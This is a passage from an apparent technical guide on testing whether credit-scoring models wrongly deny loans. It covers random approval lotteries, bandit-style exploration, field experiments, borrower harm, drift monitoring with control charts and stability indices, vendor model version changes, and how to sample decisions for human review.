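Halving the size of every loan would roughly halve the expected loss, but a small loan may be easier to repay than the one the applicant asked for. The Nigerian lender drew each approved applicant's maximum first loan at random from five amounts between about $3 and $36. A lender that varies the amount this way can check whether loan size affects repayment.

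The loss budget has to limit the number and size of loans in advance, because most of the money will have been lent before defaults appear. It should also allow for bad luck. If 27% of the 200 borrowers defaulted, the loss would be about $153,000. Stopping early when the first results look bad tends to make the final default rates too high, because unlucky samples end early while lucky ones continue.

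For each applicant in the draw, the lender should record the predicted risk, the chance of selection, the result of the draw and what the lender actually did. Each person's result should stay fixed for a period such as a year. Otherwise people could improve their chances by applying repeatedly, and the recorded chance of selection would be wrong.

Staff can undo the randomness by refusing loans to some of the applicants selected. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a South African lender whose computer randomly picked some rejected applicants and told loan officers to approve them. The officers' pay gave them a reason to avoid risk, and they made the loan in only 53% of those cases. They presumably chose the applicants they trusted most, so those borrowers' repayment can't be used to predict how everyone the computer selected would have repaid.

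Tying managers' pay or targets to default rates can also discourage them from running the lottery. Adding 200 random approvals to model A's loans would raise its default rate from 5.0% to about 5.5%. The lender should report the randomly approved loans separately and charge their losses to a testing budget, so that managers aren't penalized for collecting the data.

If the lender counts defaults over the first year, it then has to wait a year for each loan's final result. Missed first payments can give an early warning, but counting only the loans that have already failed or finished would distort the default rate. When the results are in, the lender should keep some of the loans out of training so it can test the retrained model fairly.

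Random approvals can also supply an assumption that other methods need. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a training method that allows for the worst plausible outcome among rejected applicants. It requires a limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar people. Lenders can't estimate this limit from approved loans alone when a strict threshold decides every application. In the paper's simulation, the true limit was 0.15. A cautious estimate averaged 0.457 with 200 random approvals and 0.207 with 10,000. Even so, using the estimate from 2,000 loans, 0.287, left the model's error almost unchanged.

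### Fixed lotteries and adaptive exploration

A fixed lottery keeps the same chances of approval throughout, while adaptive methods change them as repayment results arrive, so that the lender stops spending money on groups that repay badly. Many of these methods come from the study of bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and using the best one found so far.

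Thompson sampling is a well-known example. Suppose a lender has made 20 loans to a group it used to deny, and four borrowers defaulted. That 20% default rate is above the break-even rate of 13.8%, but with so few loans the true rate could easily be lower. For each new applicant from the group, the program draws a possible default rate at random, favoring rates that are more likely given the results, and approves the loan if the drawn rate is below 13.8%. If the lender began with no opinion about the group, the applicant would have about a 15% chance of approval. After 200 loans and 40 defaults, the chance would be less than 1%. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a similar rule for deciding which insurance claims to investigate. Its simulations suggest that the rule learns correctly over time, but the paper doesn't prove it.

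Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, argues that standard bandit methods do worse than they could in lending because they aren't designed for decisions where denying an applicant reveals nothing about whether they would have repaid. Wei scores a repaid loan as 1 − c, a default as −c and a denial as zero, where c is the break-even chance of repayment. For the lender in the example, c is 86.2%. When all applicants look alike, the best rule is to keep approving them while their observed repayment rate stays above a threshold that rises with the number of loans made. The threshold starts low because a few early defaults may be bad luck, and what the lender learns will improve many later decisions.

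Learning policies may also increase risk to reduce the divide between accepted and rejected people. In an earlier lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, their policy approved more applicants than a comparison policy that had data on every outcome.

Adaptive methods work best when results come quickly, but loan results come slowly. A lender that made 500 exploratory loans a month and waited a year for each outcome would have made 6,000 before it knew how the first month's borrowers had done. An adaptive method may also stop selecting applicants from a small group after a few unlucky defaults. As Chien and colleagues point out, its guarantees usually concern total performance over the whole population, which excluding a small group hardly affects. Because applicants' chances of approval keep changing in response to earlier outcomes, the final default rates are also harder to estimate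 and to explain to an auditor.

A fixed lottery is usually better for testing, and the lender can run a small one permanently even if it also explores adaptively. The permanent lottery guarantees some data on every eligible group and can reveal a change in how denied applicants would repay. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making a fixed 8% of decisions at random lowered the existing policy's score by about 0.5%. But the score isn't cash profit, and choosing the wrong way to collect a debt probably costs less than making a bad loan. In the 200-loan example, the lender approved 6.7% of denied applicants and gave up 2.6% of its profit.

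### What lenders found when they tried it

Monedo, the online lender in Spain, made the random loans described in the previous section without scoring the applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues' sample therefore represented everyone who applied, including people Monedo would normally have approved. The sample's default rate was 66%, compared with 39% for loans approved in the ordinary way.

Monedo had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants, which allows a rough estimate for the people it normally denied. At a 30% approval rate,

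0.66 = 0.30 × 0.39 + 0.70 × (default rate of the denied)

gives a default rate of about 78%. At approval rates of 20% and 40%, it would be 73% and 84%. Most of the denials were therefore right, though somewhere between a sixth and a quarter of the people denied would have repaid.

The random loans also exposed faults in the model. Kozodoi and colleagues found that a model trained on normally approved borrowers gave more optimistic predictions than one trained on the random sample. At least one of the five most important features they examined raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other, an error that an analyst could not have found using only the approved loans.

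The South African experiment led to a different conclusion, that branch staff had probably been too strict, at least with the applicants whom loan officers were willing to approve. The lender's managers had suspected this, so they agreed to the experiment, which ran in 2004 and 2005. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, puts the sample at 787 rejected applicants. Loan officers had first excluded anyone they considered egregiously uncreditworthy. The typical loan was $127 for four months at an annual rate of 200%. Karlan and Zinman found some evidence that the extra loans were profitable, although much less so than the lender's ordinary ones, and the size of the profit depended on assumptions about costs and risk. A bank holding company absorbed the lender before it could apply the result.

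These lenders had different applicants and set different limits, so another lender can't predict its own results from theirs. The South African lender sampled only applicants just below the approval cutoff, where a rejected loan is most likely to have been profitable, while Monedo's sample included people far below it.

The Nigerian experiment was the largest. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the lender automatically approved 4% of all new applicants, regardless of credit score, and put another 4% through the normal process for comparison. The two groups totaled 46,937 people. Among the 1,618 people the researchers surveyed from both groups, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. Those figures mix people above and below the usual cut-off, so they don't show how often applicants the lender would normally deny defaulted. The researchers were studying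 borrowers' welfare, and their results bear more on whether such a lottery is ethical than on repayment.

### Harm to borrowers and the fairness of a lottery

At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 people who received unscored loans fell at least three months behind on payments. Default can damage a credit record and block later loans. Chien and colleagues add that applicants may take an offer as a sign that the lender expects them to manage the debt, so some may borrow who otherwise would not.

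The experiments found less harm than this might suggest. In Nigeria, applicants below the cut-off who were approved at random borrowed about $30 more over roughly three months, and their subjective well-being rose by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly because they were less depressed. The researchers ruled out large short-term changes in income and spending. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), again reports a substantial gain in well-being for people who would otherwise have been denied. In South Africa, applicants whom the computer selected for approval were more likely to keep their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry six to twelve months later. They did worse on measures of depression and stress, though a summary by the MIT research centre J-PAL reports fewer symptoms of depression among men. The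 selected applicants' credit scores were no lower after 15 to 27 months.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a similar experiment with small business owners in Manila, which did not generally find the hoped-for growth in profits and household spending. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* concludes that causal studies found no harm from digital loans on average, but descriptive evidence showed more debt stress, overcharging and predatory collection. An average can hide serious harm to the minority who default. These were mostly small, short-term loans, so the findings give little reassurance about approving mortgages at random.

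A lottery treats identical applicants differently, which some people consider unfair, but those who lose are no worse off than before, since the model had already denied them. The lottery can harm winners who can't repay, so the objection about harm is stronger than the one about fairness. This is a reason to limit lotteries to applicants near the approval threshold, keep the loans small, and avoid harsh collection. Forgiving the debts of those who default would also help them, but if borrowers knew about this in advance, some might stop paying, and the lender would no longer be measuring how people repay an ordinary loan.

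Never testing denials also causes harm, though it goes unrecorded. Lending to 150 of the 300 thin-file applicants, who have an 8% default rate, would lead to about 12 defaults. If the lender then approved the whole group, about 276 people who would repay could get loans out of every 10,000 new applicants. If no such group existed, the test would cause some borrowers to default and only confirm that the model was right. A lender can't know beforehand whether such a group exists, but it can start where it has reason to doubt the model, such as in a group with few past loans or after a sudden fall in approvals. Including applicants with a predicted default risk of 70% is harder to justify, because most would be harmed and lending to them might lose money even if the model had greatly overestimated their risk.

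Lenders can also tell denied applicants what to change, such as paying down a debt, and approve them once they do. In the simulation by Chien and colleagues where 1% random approval raised the excluded group's approval rate to 14.6%, this advice alone raised it to 41.6%, and both together raised it to 53.0%. The simulation assumed that every denied applicant followed the advice, but not all real applicants would. The advice also fails when no change applicants can make would overcome the model's mistake. In one such simulation, the group's approval rate stayed at zero however much its members improved the features they could control.

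## Testing the model continuously after deployment

A random approval sample takes a year to show whether this month's denials were right. During that year the lender keeps using the model, and the model may not behave as it did at launch. Different people may apply, the relationship between applicants' features and repayment may change, or someone may alter the model or its input data. These are all forms of drift. A lender therefore needs to test continuously, including with tests that work before anyone knows who defaulted.

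### When each signal arrives

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the usual definition of default as three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, so a lender using it waits a year for the results. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months. A monitoring schedule should start with the signals that arrive sooner.

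| When | What to check | Typical problem it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Number of applications, missing data, approvals | A broken data feed or a wrongly entered threshold |
| Weekly | Approval rate overall and by segment, average predicted risk, disagreement with a challenger model | A model or policy that has become stricter or looser |
| Monthly, and after every change to the system | Benchmark applications, stability of inputs and scores | A changed model, or different applicants |
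| 1 to 6 months after lending | Missed first payments, loans 30 days late | Worse borrowers, or early signs of a recession |
| 12 months or more after lending | Defaults, calibration, AUC, results of the random approval sample | Wrong predictions, including wrongful denials |

A lender that relied on the last row alone could miss a failure for a long time. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that went off when the precision of a model using mental-health data fell by more than 5%. When outcomes were available instantly, the alarm went off soon after the model began to fail. With realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulation. Lending has the same timing problem.

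The lender should build the same delay into any trial of its monitoring plan on old data. *PaMIR* (2026), an open benchmark of public credit-default data sets, scores each applicant on arrival and releases the outcome only after a set delay, so retraining can use only the outcomes a lender would have had by then. Without the delay, the model could learn from defaults that had not yet happened at that point in the trial.

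### Comparing loans of the same age

Older loans have had more time to default, so a lender should group its loans by month of origin, or vintage, and compare the vintages at the same age. Suppose a lender made 1,000 loans in each of four months and checked them the following January. The table shows the share of each vintage that had defaulted by each age.

| Month of origin | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
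|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| April | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.2% | – |
| July | 1.5% | 4.4% | – | – |
| October | 1.6% | – | – | – |

The July loans are defaulting at almost 1.5 times the rate of the January loans at the same age, and the October loans have started no better. A lender that expects 5% of its loans to default could miss this, because only 152 of the 4,000 loans (3.8%) have defaulted altogether.

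The pooled rate can also make lending look worse than it is. If all four months had followed January's pattern, the pooled rate would be 3.3%. If the lender had also halved its lending from July onward, the rate would be 3.7%, because there would be fewer young loans to dilute the old ones. A credit committee that mistook this for rising risk might tighten the threshold again, which would push the pooled rate up further.

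A later vintage of loans may default less only because the lender denied more applicants, so each month's approval rate should appear next to its default rate.

### A control chart for approvals

A control chart plots a rate over time between limits that chance alone should rarely breach. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the limits for a proportion:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

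where p is the normal rate and n is the number of cases. For a lender with 1,000 applicants a week and a normal approval rate of 70%, the square root (the standard error) is 1.45 percentage points. The limits are therefore about 65.7% and 74.3%, and a week at 60% is far outside them.

The alarm should go off whether approvals jump or drop. If a credit bureau's feed fails and the software reads the missing debts as zero, approvals may jump, and the lender will start making loans that borrowers can't repay.

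The lender should fix the normal approval rate and change it only by a recorded decision. Suppose the lender instead recalculates the normal rate each week from the previous four weeks, and approvals drop by half a percentage point a week. Each week's rate will be on average only 1.25 points below the recalculated normal rate, well inside the limits, even as approvals fall from 70% to 57% in six months. If the normal rate stays fixed at 70%, the expected rate falls below the lower limit in the ninth week.

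The formula assumes that applicants are independent and that the same kinds of people apply each week. Paydays and marketing campaigns break that assumption. If past weeks varied more than the formula predicts, the lender should set wider limits based on that variation.

Recent results from Upstart, an online lending platform, show why approvals need to be tracked separately. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the share of applications that ended in a loan fell from 23.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 20.6% in the third. That share also depends on whether applicants accept their offers, but the chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed the fall mainly to fewer approvals. He also said that the model was separating good risks from bad better than ever and that credit performance was exceptionally strong, so someone who monitored only ranking and defaults would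 have missed the fall in approvals.

American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart's lending came to $2.9 billion, against the $3.3 billion analysts expected. The company's model had reacted to signs of economic stress that soon faded. Chief executive David Girouard conceded that it was "maybe overreacting", but argued that this was better than reacting too little, and said "we don't overrule the model". Gu blamed part of the swing on sampling error and expected a new calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly changes. If applications had become loans at the earlier rate, the quarter's roughly 2.1 million applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans, though a different mix of applicants may explain some of that gap.

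In April 2026 an investor sued the lending platform Upstart, alleging that its Model 22 was calibrated too conservatively, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI Related Securities Suit* (2026) also reports the claim that executives had overstated the model's accuracy and its tendency to raise approvals. These are allegations, but they suggest that denying too many loans can be expensive for the lender too.

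### The population stability index

Banks commonly check for drift with the population stability index, which compares how applicants divide among groups now with how they divided when the lender built the model:

index = sum over groups of (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

The groups can be bands of income, bands of predicted risk, or simply "approved" and "denied". Du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis the rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

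For the fall in approvals from 70% to 60%, the index is

(0.6 − 0.7) × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + (0.4 − 0.3) × ln(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.015 + 0.029 = 0.044

The control chart would raise an alarm at once, but the index would stay below half the level that warrants attention. The index would reach 0.1 only if approvals fell to about 55%, and 0.25 only if they fell to about 46%. Upstart's fall from 23.9% to 20.6% gives an index of 0.006.

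The usual levels don't account for the number of applicants or groups. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution. With two groups and 1,000 applicants, the index would exceed 0.004 by chance only one week in twenty, so 0.044 is strong evidence of change. With ten groups and 100 applicants, it would exceed 0.1 by chance about one week in three. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) sets out how many applicants and expected cases per group a lender needs to rely on the chi-square approximation.

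With very large samples, by contrast, a standard test can flag a change that hardly matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a population that moves from 50% men to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. They suggest reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each group. For the fall from 70% to 60%, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.3, or 90%, which a credit committee can understand without statistical training.

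If the model denies everyone, the approved group is empty and the index becomes infinite. The lender should check that its software raises an alarm when this happens, because some dashboards may show an infinite value as a blank.

The index also doesn't show why a variable changed. Suppose a lender's model treats more than two recent credit inquiries as a sign of high risk. A new competitor enters the market and checks everyone's file for its advertising, so everybody gains an inquiry. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, these people now look riskier, though their actual risk hasn't changed. The index for that variable would rise, but someone would still have to find out why before the lender denied these people loans.

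### Sequential tests

Suppose a tester runs an ordinary significance test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing changes all year and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

Staff who get false alarms every year may start to ignore real ones. Three-standard-error limits reduce the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 13%, but they are slow to catch small changes. If the true approval rate slipped to 67%, the weekly rate would take about five and a half weeks on average to fall below the lower limit.

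Sequential tests add up evidence over time and let the tester check it as often as they like, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. A sequential test can be understood as a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the approval rate is still at least 70%. To bet on a fall to 67%, the tester multiplies the money by 0.33/0.30, or 1.10, after each denial and by 0.67/0.70, or 0.957, after each approval.

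If the true rate is 70%, the bet is fair:

0.7 × 0.957 + 0.3 × 1.10 = 1

so the money doesn't grow on average. Someone playing a fair game from $1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. The tester therefore raises the alarm at $20 and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life. If approvals do drop to 67%, the money reaches $20 after about 1,400 applicants, or a week and a half. If they drop to 60%, it takes about 250. A second bet on a rise to 73% would cover the other direction, with both alarms moved to $40 to keep the total risk at 5%.

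The same method works for losses once they are known. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses it to test whether a deployed model's expected error has risen above a set limit, without assuming how the data will change.

A bet that runs through a long quiet period loses nearly all its money, so it is slow to detect a later fall in approvals. The usual remedy is to keep starting new bets, which replaces the lifetime guarantee with a limit on how often false alarms occur. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) describes one such rule whose false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average.

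### Separating a changed level from a worse ranking

When outcomes arrive and the predictions look wrong, the lender has to decide whether to adjust the probabilities or review the whole model. Xu studied this choice on 1.3 million American mortgages, using early repayment as the outcome instead of default. The analysis starts from the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds

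where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If the predictions are right, a is 0 and b is 1. A recession that raises everyone's risk of default would raise a, the level. If b, the slope, falls toward zero, people with high and low predictions are turning out more alike, so the model is losing its value as a guide.

To test the slope alone, Xu takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and checks only whether those repayments came from the loans with the highest predictions. This way, a wave of refinancing that affects every borrower can't set off the alarm.

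Lenders often watch AUC month by month for the same purpose, but most of its movement may be meaningless. When Xu simulated months with a constant slope, the simulations reproduced 78% of the variance in a regularly retrained model's AUC from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 to 2025. These estimates are very uncertain, and the second could be anywhere from 48% to 100%.

In the later period, the level test raised an alarm in January 2018 for both the retrained model and a copy frozen in 2015. The main test for a weak slope raised no alarm for either. A separate test for any change in the slope flagged a decline in the frozen copy's slope in April 2018. Under Xu's scheme, a team recalibrates the model after a level alarm and reviews it after a fall in the slope.

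For a lender worried about denying too many loans, the direction of a level alarm matters most. If fewer borrowers default than the model predicted, the threshold is probably so strict that the lender is rejecting applicants who are acceptable risks.

### What the early signals miss

Checks on inputs and scores can't detect a change in how people repay. Solozobov demonstrated this by artificially altering data on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. When applicants' features shifted, the stability index rose by up to 1.84 for the inputs and up to 0.92 for the scores. When only repayment changed, none of the monitors changed at all. This was inevitable because none of them uses repayment data, but it is a useful warning that a dashboard can show no problems even when repayment has changed.

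LendingClub's applicants changed so much over 11 years that, in later periods, the combined warning score was already at its maximum before Solozobov added any disturbance. A lender that never updates its reference data may therefore get constant warnings.

Some products estimate a model's accuracy without outcome data by assuming that its predicted probabilities are correct. Solozobov (2026) explains in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that these estimates usually become too favorable once calibration fails, which is when the lender most needs them. They are especially poor at finding wrongful denials. If the model predicts a 20% default risk for a group whose true risk is 8%, the estimate will use the 20%. A lender that breaks even at 13.8% will then appear right to deny the group, although lending to it would be profitable.

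### Benchmark applications

When approvals fall, the lender needs to know whether the applicants changed or the system did. The lender can find out by running a fixed set of applications through the complete system, including the threshold and policy rules, every month and after every change.

If live approvals fall and benchmark approvals don't, the tester should look at the applicants and the incoming data. If both fall, the model, the threshold or a rule has become stricter. If only benchmark approvals fall, the model may have become stricter while stronger applicants kept live approvals up.

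A useful test set might contain 400 past applications from across the range of predicted risk, 100 close to the approval threshold, and 100 constructed ones. Half of the constructed applicants should be plainly strong, such as one with a long record of repayment, steady income, large savings and a small loan request. The lender's credit officers should agree in advance that every strong applicant must be approved, and the system fails if it denies even one. The other half should be plainly weak, so that a model that approves everyone also fails. Each important segment needs its own strong cases, such as an applicant with little credit history but years of regular saving and rent payments.

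The benchmark includes applications near the threshold because small changes in the model affect their decisions first. Han compared two versions of a simple statistical credit model, the second trained on more data. Their AUCs were almost identical (0.7901 and 0.7899), but 23 of 1,937 applicants got a different decision. The first version had put all 23 applicants' predicted risks within about 1.6 percentage points of a cut-off. One applicant's predicted risk fell from 55.8% to 54.9%, which changed the decision from a denial to a referral to a person. The benchmark log should therefore keep the predicted risks as well as the decisions.

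A benchmark set of loan applications goes out of date. Inflation makes an old income look low, and a new model may need data that old applications lack. The lender can replace a quarter of the set each year and keep the rest as a common core. Before retiring the old set, it should run the same version of the model on both sets. If the model approves 62% of the old set and 58% of the new one, the four-point gap comes from the applications. If a later version approves 53% of the new set, that is equivalent to about 57% of the old one, and the lender can use the results on the core to check whether this adjustment is reasonable.

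The benchmark must also stay out of the training data and away from the model's developers and vendors. Otherwise they could tune the model to approve the benchmark's strong cases and leave real applicants no better off.

### Models that change under the lender

A lender that uses a vendor's language model may find that the vendor has replaced it. Han tested the effect of such a change by running the 32 invented financial cases described earlier on four dated releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The releases spanned 185 days, and the cases and instructions stayed the same. The second release gave the same verdicts as the first. Agreement with the original verdicts then fell to 29 of 32 cases (0.906).

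Every changed verdict was more conservative, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases also changed the verdicts in different cases, so a lender couldn't have found the affected decisions from the overall agreement figure.

Three changes in 32 cases are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 25%, and only eight of the cases concerned credit. The newer verdicts may also have been better. But a lender that changed nothing itself would still have had a stricter system. If each release makes the system slightly stricter, it could deny many more people after several releases.

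Fixing the model version only partly keeps verdicts consistent. A different Claude model, pinned to one dated release with its randomness setting at zero, still departed from its usual verdict in one of 320 runs. Anthropic had removed that setting for a newer Opus model, which in one of 960 runs referred an applicant it otherwise clearly approved.

Han concludes that an institution should renew a system's decision-making authority whenever the model or the arrangement around it changes, instead of waiting for an annual review. The lender's contract should require the vendor to give notice of each new release and enough time to run the benchmark before the switch. The lender should also record the version behind every decision. If the vendor won't agree, the lender can run a model on its own computers or leave the final decision to a person.

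### Challenger models and segments

A challenger is a second model that receives the same applications as the live one. Solozobov describes two common arrangements. Some firms let the challenger decide a small share of real cases, while others, including the payment company Adyen, run "ghost" models whose outputs have no effect.

Suppose in one week the live model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and the challenger would approve 700. If 580 applicants are in both groups, the challenger would approve 120 people whom the live model denied. A tester can examine what those 120 have in common and put some of them in the approval lottery.

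A challenger trained on the same loans may share the live model's mistakes, and then the two will agree while both are wrong. An old scorecard or a frozen copy of last year's model is a useful addition. It will become outdated, as Xu's frozen copy did, but it won't become stricter just because the live model has.

All of these comparisons need to be made separately for each segment. In the earlier example, 7% of applicants had thin credit files. At 1,000 applicants a week, that is 70 people, and model A approves 40 of them. If the model began denying all 70, the overall approval rate would fall from 70% to 66%, which is still inside the control limits. A separate chart for thin-file applicants would have limits of about 39% and 75%, so an approval rate of zero would breach them in the first week. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, so it helps to chart four-week totals for small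 groups as well.

More charts mean more false alarms. If a lender charts 20 segments weekly with three-standard-error limits, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is about 94%. The lender can widen the limits for each segment or require a second signal before taking drastic action.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

The lender should write its response plan before the first alarm, when the people involved have less reason to explain an alarm away.

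| Trigger | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One chart or index outside its limits | The model's owner | Find the cause within two working days |
| Two kinds of signal agree, or a segment's approvals halve | The owner and an independent validator | Send new denials to people for review, and call the credit committee within a week |
| The system denies a plainly strong benchmark applicant, or approves almost everyone or no one | A duty officer who can act alone | Pause the model the same day and switch to the replacement |
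| Year-old loans default much more or less than predicted | The validator and the credit committee | Recalibrate the model or rebuild it, and reconsider the threshold |

The duty officer's pay shouldn't depend on lending volume or the default rate. The validator, not the team that built the model, should decide when to restart it.

Solozobov proposes a similar series of steps, from more manual review to a full rollback, including a switch to a stricter lending policy. That switch makes sense if the lender fears fraud or a wave of defaults, but if the alarm was about the model denying too many people, it would make the problem worse.

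Pausing a model without a replacement has much the same effect as denying everyone. Someone who must complete a house purchase on Friday can't wait for an investigation. The best substitute is usually the last version that passed the benchmark, so the lender should keep that version ready to run and practice the switch at least once a year. Before switching, it should rerun the benchmark on the old version, in case a data supplier has since changed a field. A lender that depends on a hosted language model also needs a simpler scorecard as a backup, because it can't fall back on a version the vendor has retired.

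People can take over from the model only if there are enough of them. At half an hour per file, reviewing 1,000 applications a week would require about 13 full-time reviewers. With a 60% approval rate, reviewing only the 400 denials would require five or six.

Once the lender has fixed the fault, it should rescore everyone the system denied since it last passed the benchmark. Two weeks at a 60% approval rate instead of 70% means about 200 extra denials. The lender should contact the applicants whom the corrected system would approve and offer to reopen their applications, since most of them can't know that the model was at fault.

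## Choosing which decisions people should review

After an alarm, a lender may have people check every new denial for a while. It can't do that in ordinary weeks, so it has to choose which decisions they review. Reviewing outliers, the decisions that look odd beside the rest, is an efficient way to find isolated errors, but it can miss a model that is wrong about everybody in the same way.

### Four ways a decision can stand out

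The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, mentions outlier analysis and comparison with other models as ways to check a model, but doesn't prescribe a method. In lending, an application or decision can stand out in at least four ways.

It may have unusual inputs. Range checks catch simple cases, such as an applicant who entered a yearly income as a monthly one. Other errors show only when the program looks at several variables together, by measuring how far an application lies from similar past ones:

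distance = √(sum over variables of ((applicant's value − past applicant's value) / standard deviation)²)

The lender could flag the 1% of applications that lie farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbor. Suppose applicants average 40 years old with 12 years of credit history, with standard deviations of 12 and 8 years. A 22-year-old with a 25-year history is only about 1.5 standard deviations from each average, but no past applicant has that combination. The credit bureau has probably merged two people's files. This check also finds genuine applicants unlike anyone in the training data, for whom the model's predictions are little better than guesses. It misses plausible mistakes, such as an income of $3,000 that should be $3,600.

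A decision may also differ from a second model's prediction. In *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk*, Chen, Ye and Ye (2022) trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on credit card customers of a Taiwanese bank. They then trained a third model to flag customers for whom the neural network would be right and the regression wrong. It flagged 2.3% of the 7,500 test customers. The regression misclassified 63.8% of the flagged customers, and the neural network misclassified 34.5%. Across all customers, the regression misclassified 18.2%.

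The neural network predicted that every flagged customer would default, so the flag mostly found risky people whom the simpler model had cleared. It would have been much less useful for finding wrongful denials. A lender that denied everyone the neural network predicted would default would have turned away 734 test customers, of whom 234 (32%) did not default. The share among flagged customers was barely higher, so a reviewer would have done almost as well picking denials at random. On a second data set, 40% of flagged customers did not default, compared with 43% of all customers the network predicted would default. Chen and colleagues designed the flag to explain the neural network, not to find its mistakes. The previous section's list of denied applicants whom a challenger would approve is more useful for finding excessive denials.

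The lender can instead compare each decision with its decisions in similar cases. If it approved 18 of the 20 past applicants most similar to someone it has just denied, a reviewer should find out why. The cause may be a misapplied policy rule or a loan officer who treats similar applicants differently.

Applications with a predicted risk near the threshold deserve review because a small error can reverse the decision, as a small change in the model did in Han's comparison of two credit models. To choose how wide the review band should be, a lender can correct some known data errors and measure how much the predicted risks change. If most change by less than two percentage points, it can review applications within two points of the threshold. This band would still miss an applicant whose predicted risk is 60% because of another person's debts.

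Finally, a whole segment may be unusual even though each decision in it looks ordinary. Suppose a lender normally denies 30% of applicants, but denies 50 of 100 whose bank records came through one data supplier. By the control-chart formula, that denial rate is more than four standard errors above normal. Reviewers can check a random 20 of those denials for a shared cause, such as a supplier that reports joint accounts as empty. The applicants in the segment may also be riskier, or the high rate may be a false alarm, since checking many segments produces some by chance.

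### When no denial stands out

Suppose a fault makes the model give every applicant a 90% risk of default, and the lender denies all 10,000. The applicants' inputs are ordinary, no score is near the threshold, and every segment has the same denial rate. Soon each applicant's nearest neighbors will also be people the lender denied. A challenger model that receives the same faulty data may make the same decisions. A sound challenger would make different decisions in thousands of cases, but if reviewers see only the 50 largest disagreements each week, their queue will look much the same as usual.

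Lenders therefore need to combine outlier review with alarms on overall figures, such as the approval rate, and reviews of a random sample of ordinary decisions. In the earlier hypothetical pool, 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants have a true default risk of 3% or less. If the model denied everyone, a reviewer who read 100 random denials would expect to find about 30 of these applicants, many with steady incomes and long records of repayment.

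The reviewer must also be asked whether the lender's credit policy was meant to exclude these people, a question that would quickly lead them to object. If they were asked only whether the system applied the threshold correctly, they would find nothing wrong with any of the 100 denials. The sample should also include some approvals, in case the model has started to approve everyone.

### Random and targeted samples

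Take the 3,000 people whom model A denies, and suppose 2% of the denials, or 60, rest on a data error. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

and on average it contains two. Now suppose the lender has a flag for suspicious denials, and 20% of the flagged cases contain an error. Reviewers would find 20 errors in every 100 flagged files, ten times as many for the same work.

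Only the random sample can estimate how common errors are overall. A manager who applied the 20% error rate among flagged denials to all 3,000 denials would expect 600 errors instead of 60. A random sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Two errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, or 7 to 210 denials. Finding no errors wouldn't rule out a 3% error rate, which would produce that result about one time in twenty. To estimate a 2% rate to within one point, reviewers would need to check about 600 files.

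A lender can use both samples in one estimate:

total errors ≈ errors among flagged denials + number of unflagged denials × error rate in a random sample of them

If the flag picks out 150 denials, reviewers who check them all will find about 30 errors. If they also check 100 of the other 2,850 at random and find one error, the estimated total is 30 + 2,850 × 0.01, or about 59. Without the random sample, the lender would have no estimate of the roughly 30 errors among the unflagged denials.

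Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, already requires both random and targeted reviews and treats them separately. Its *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) bases a lender's defect rate on a random sample of either 10% of each month's loans or a smaller but statistically adequate number. Targeted reviews supplement that sample and can't replace it. But both kinds of review cover only loans that lenders made, so they never include a wrongful denial.

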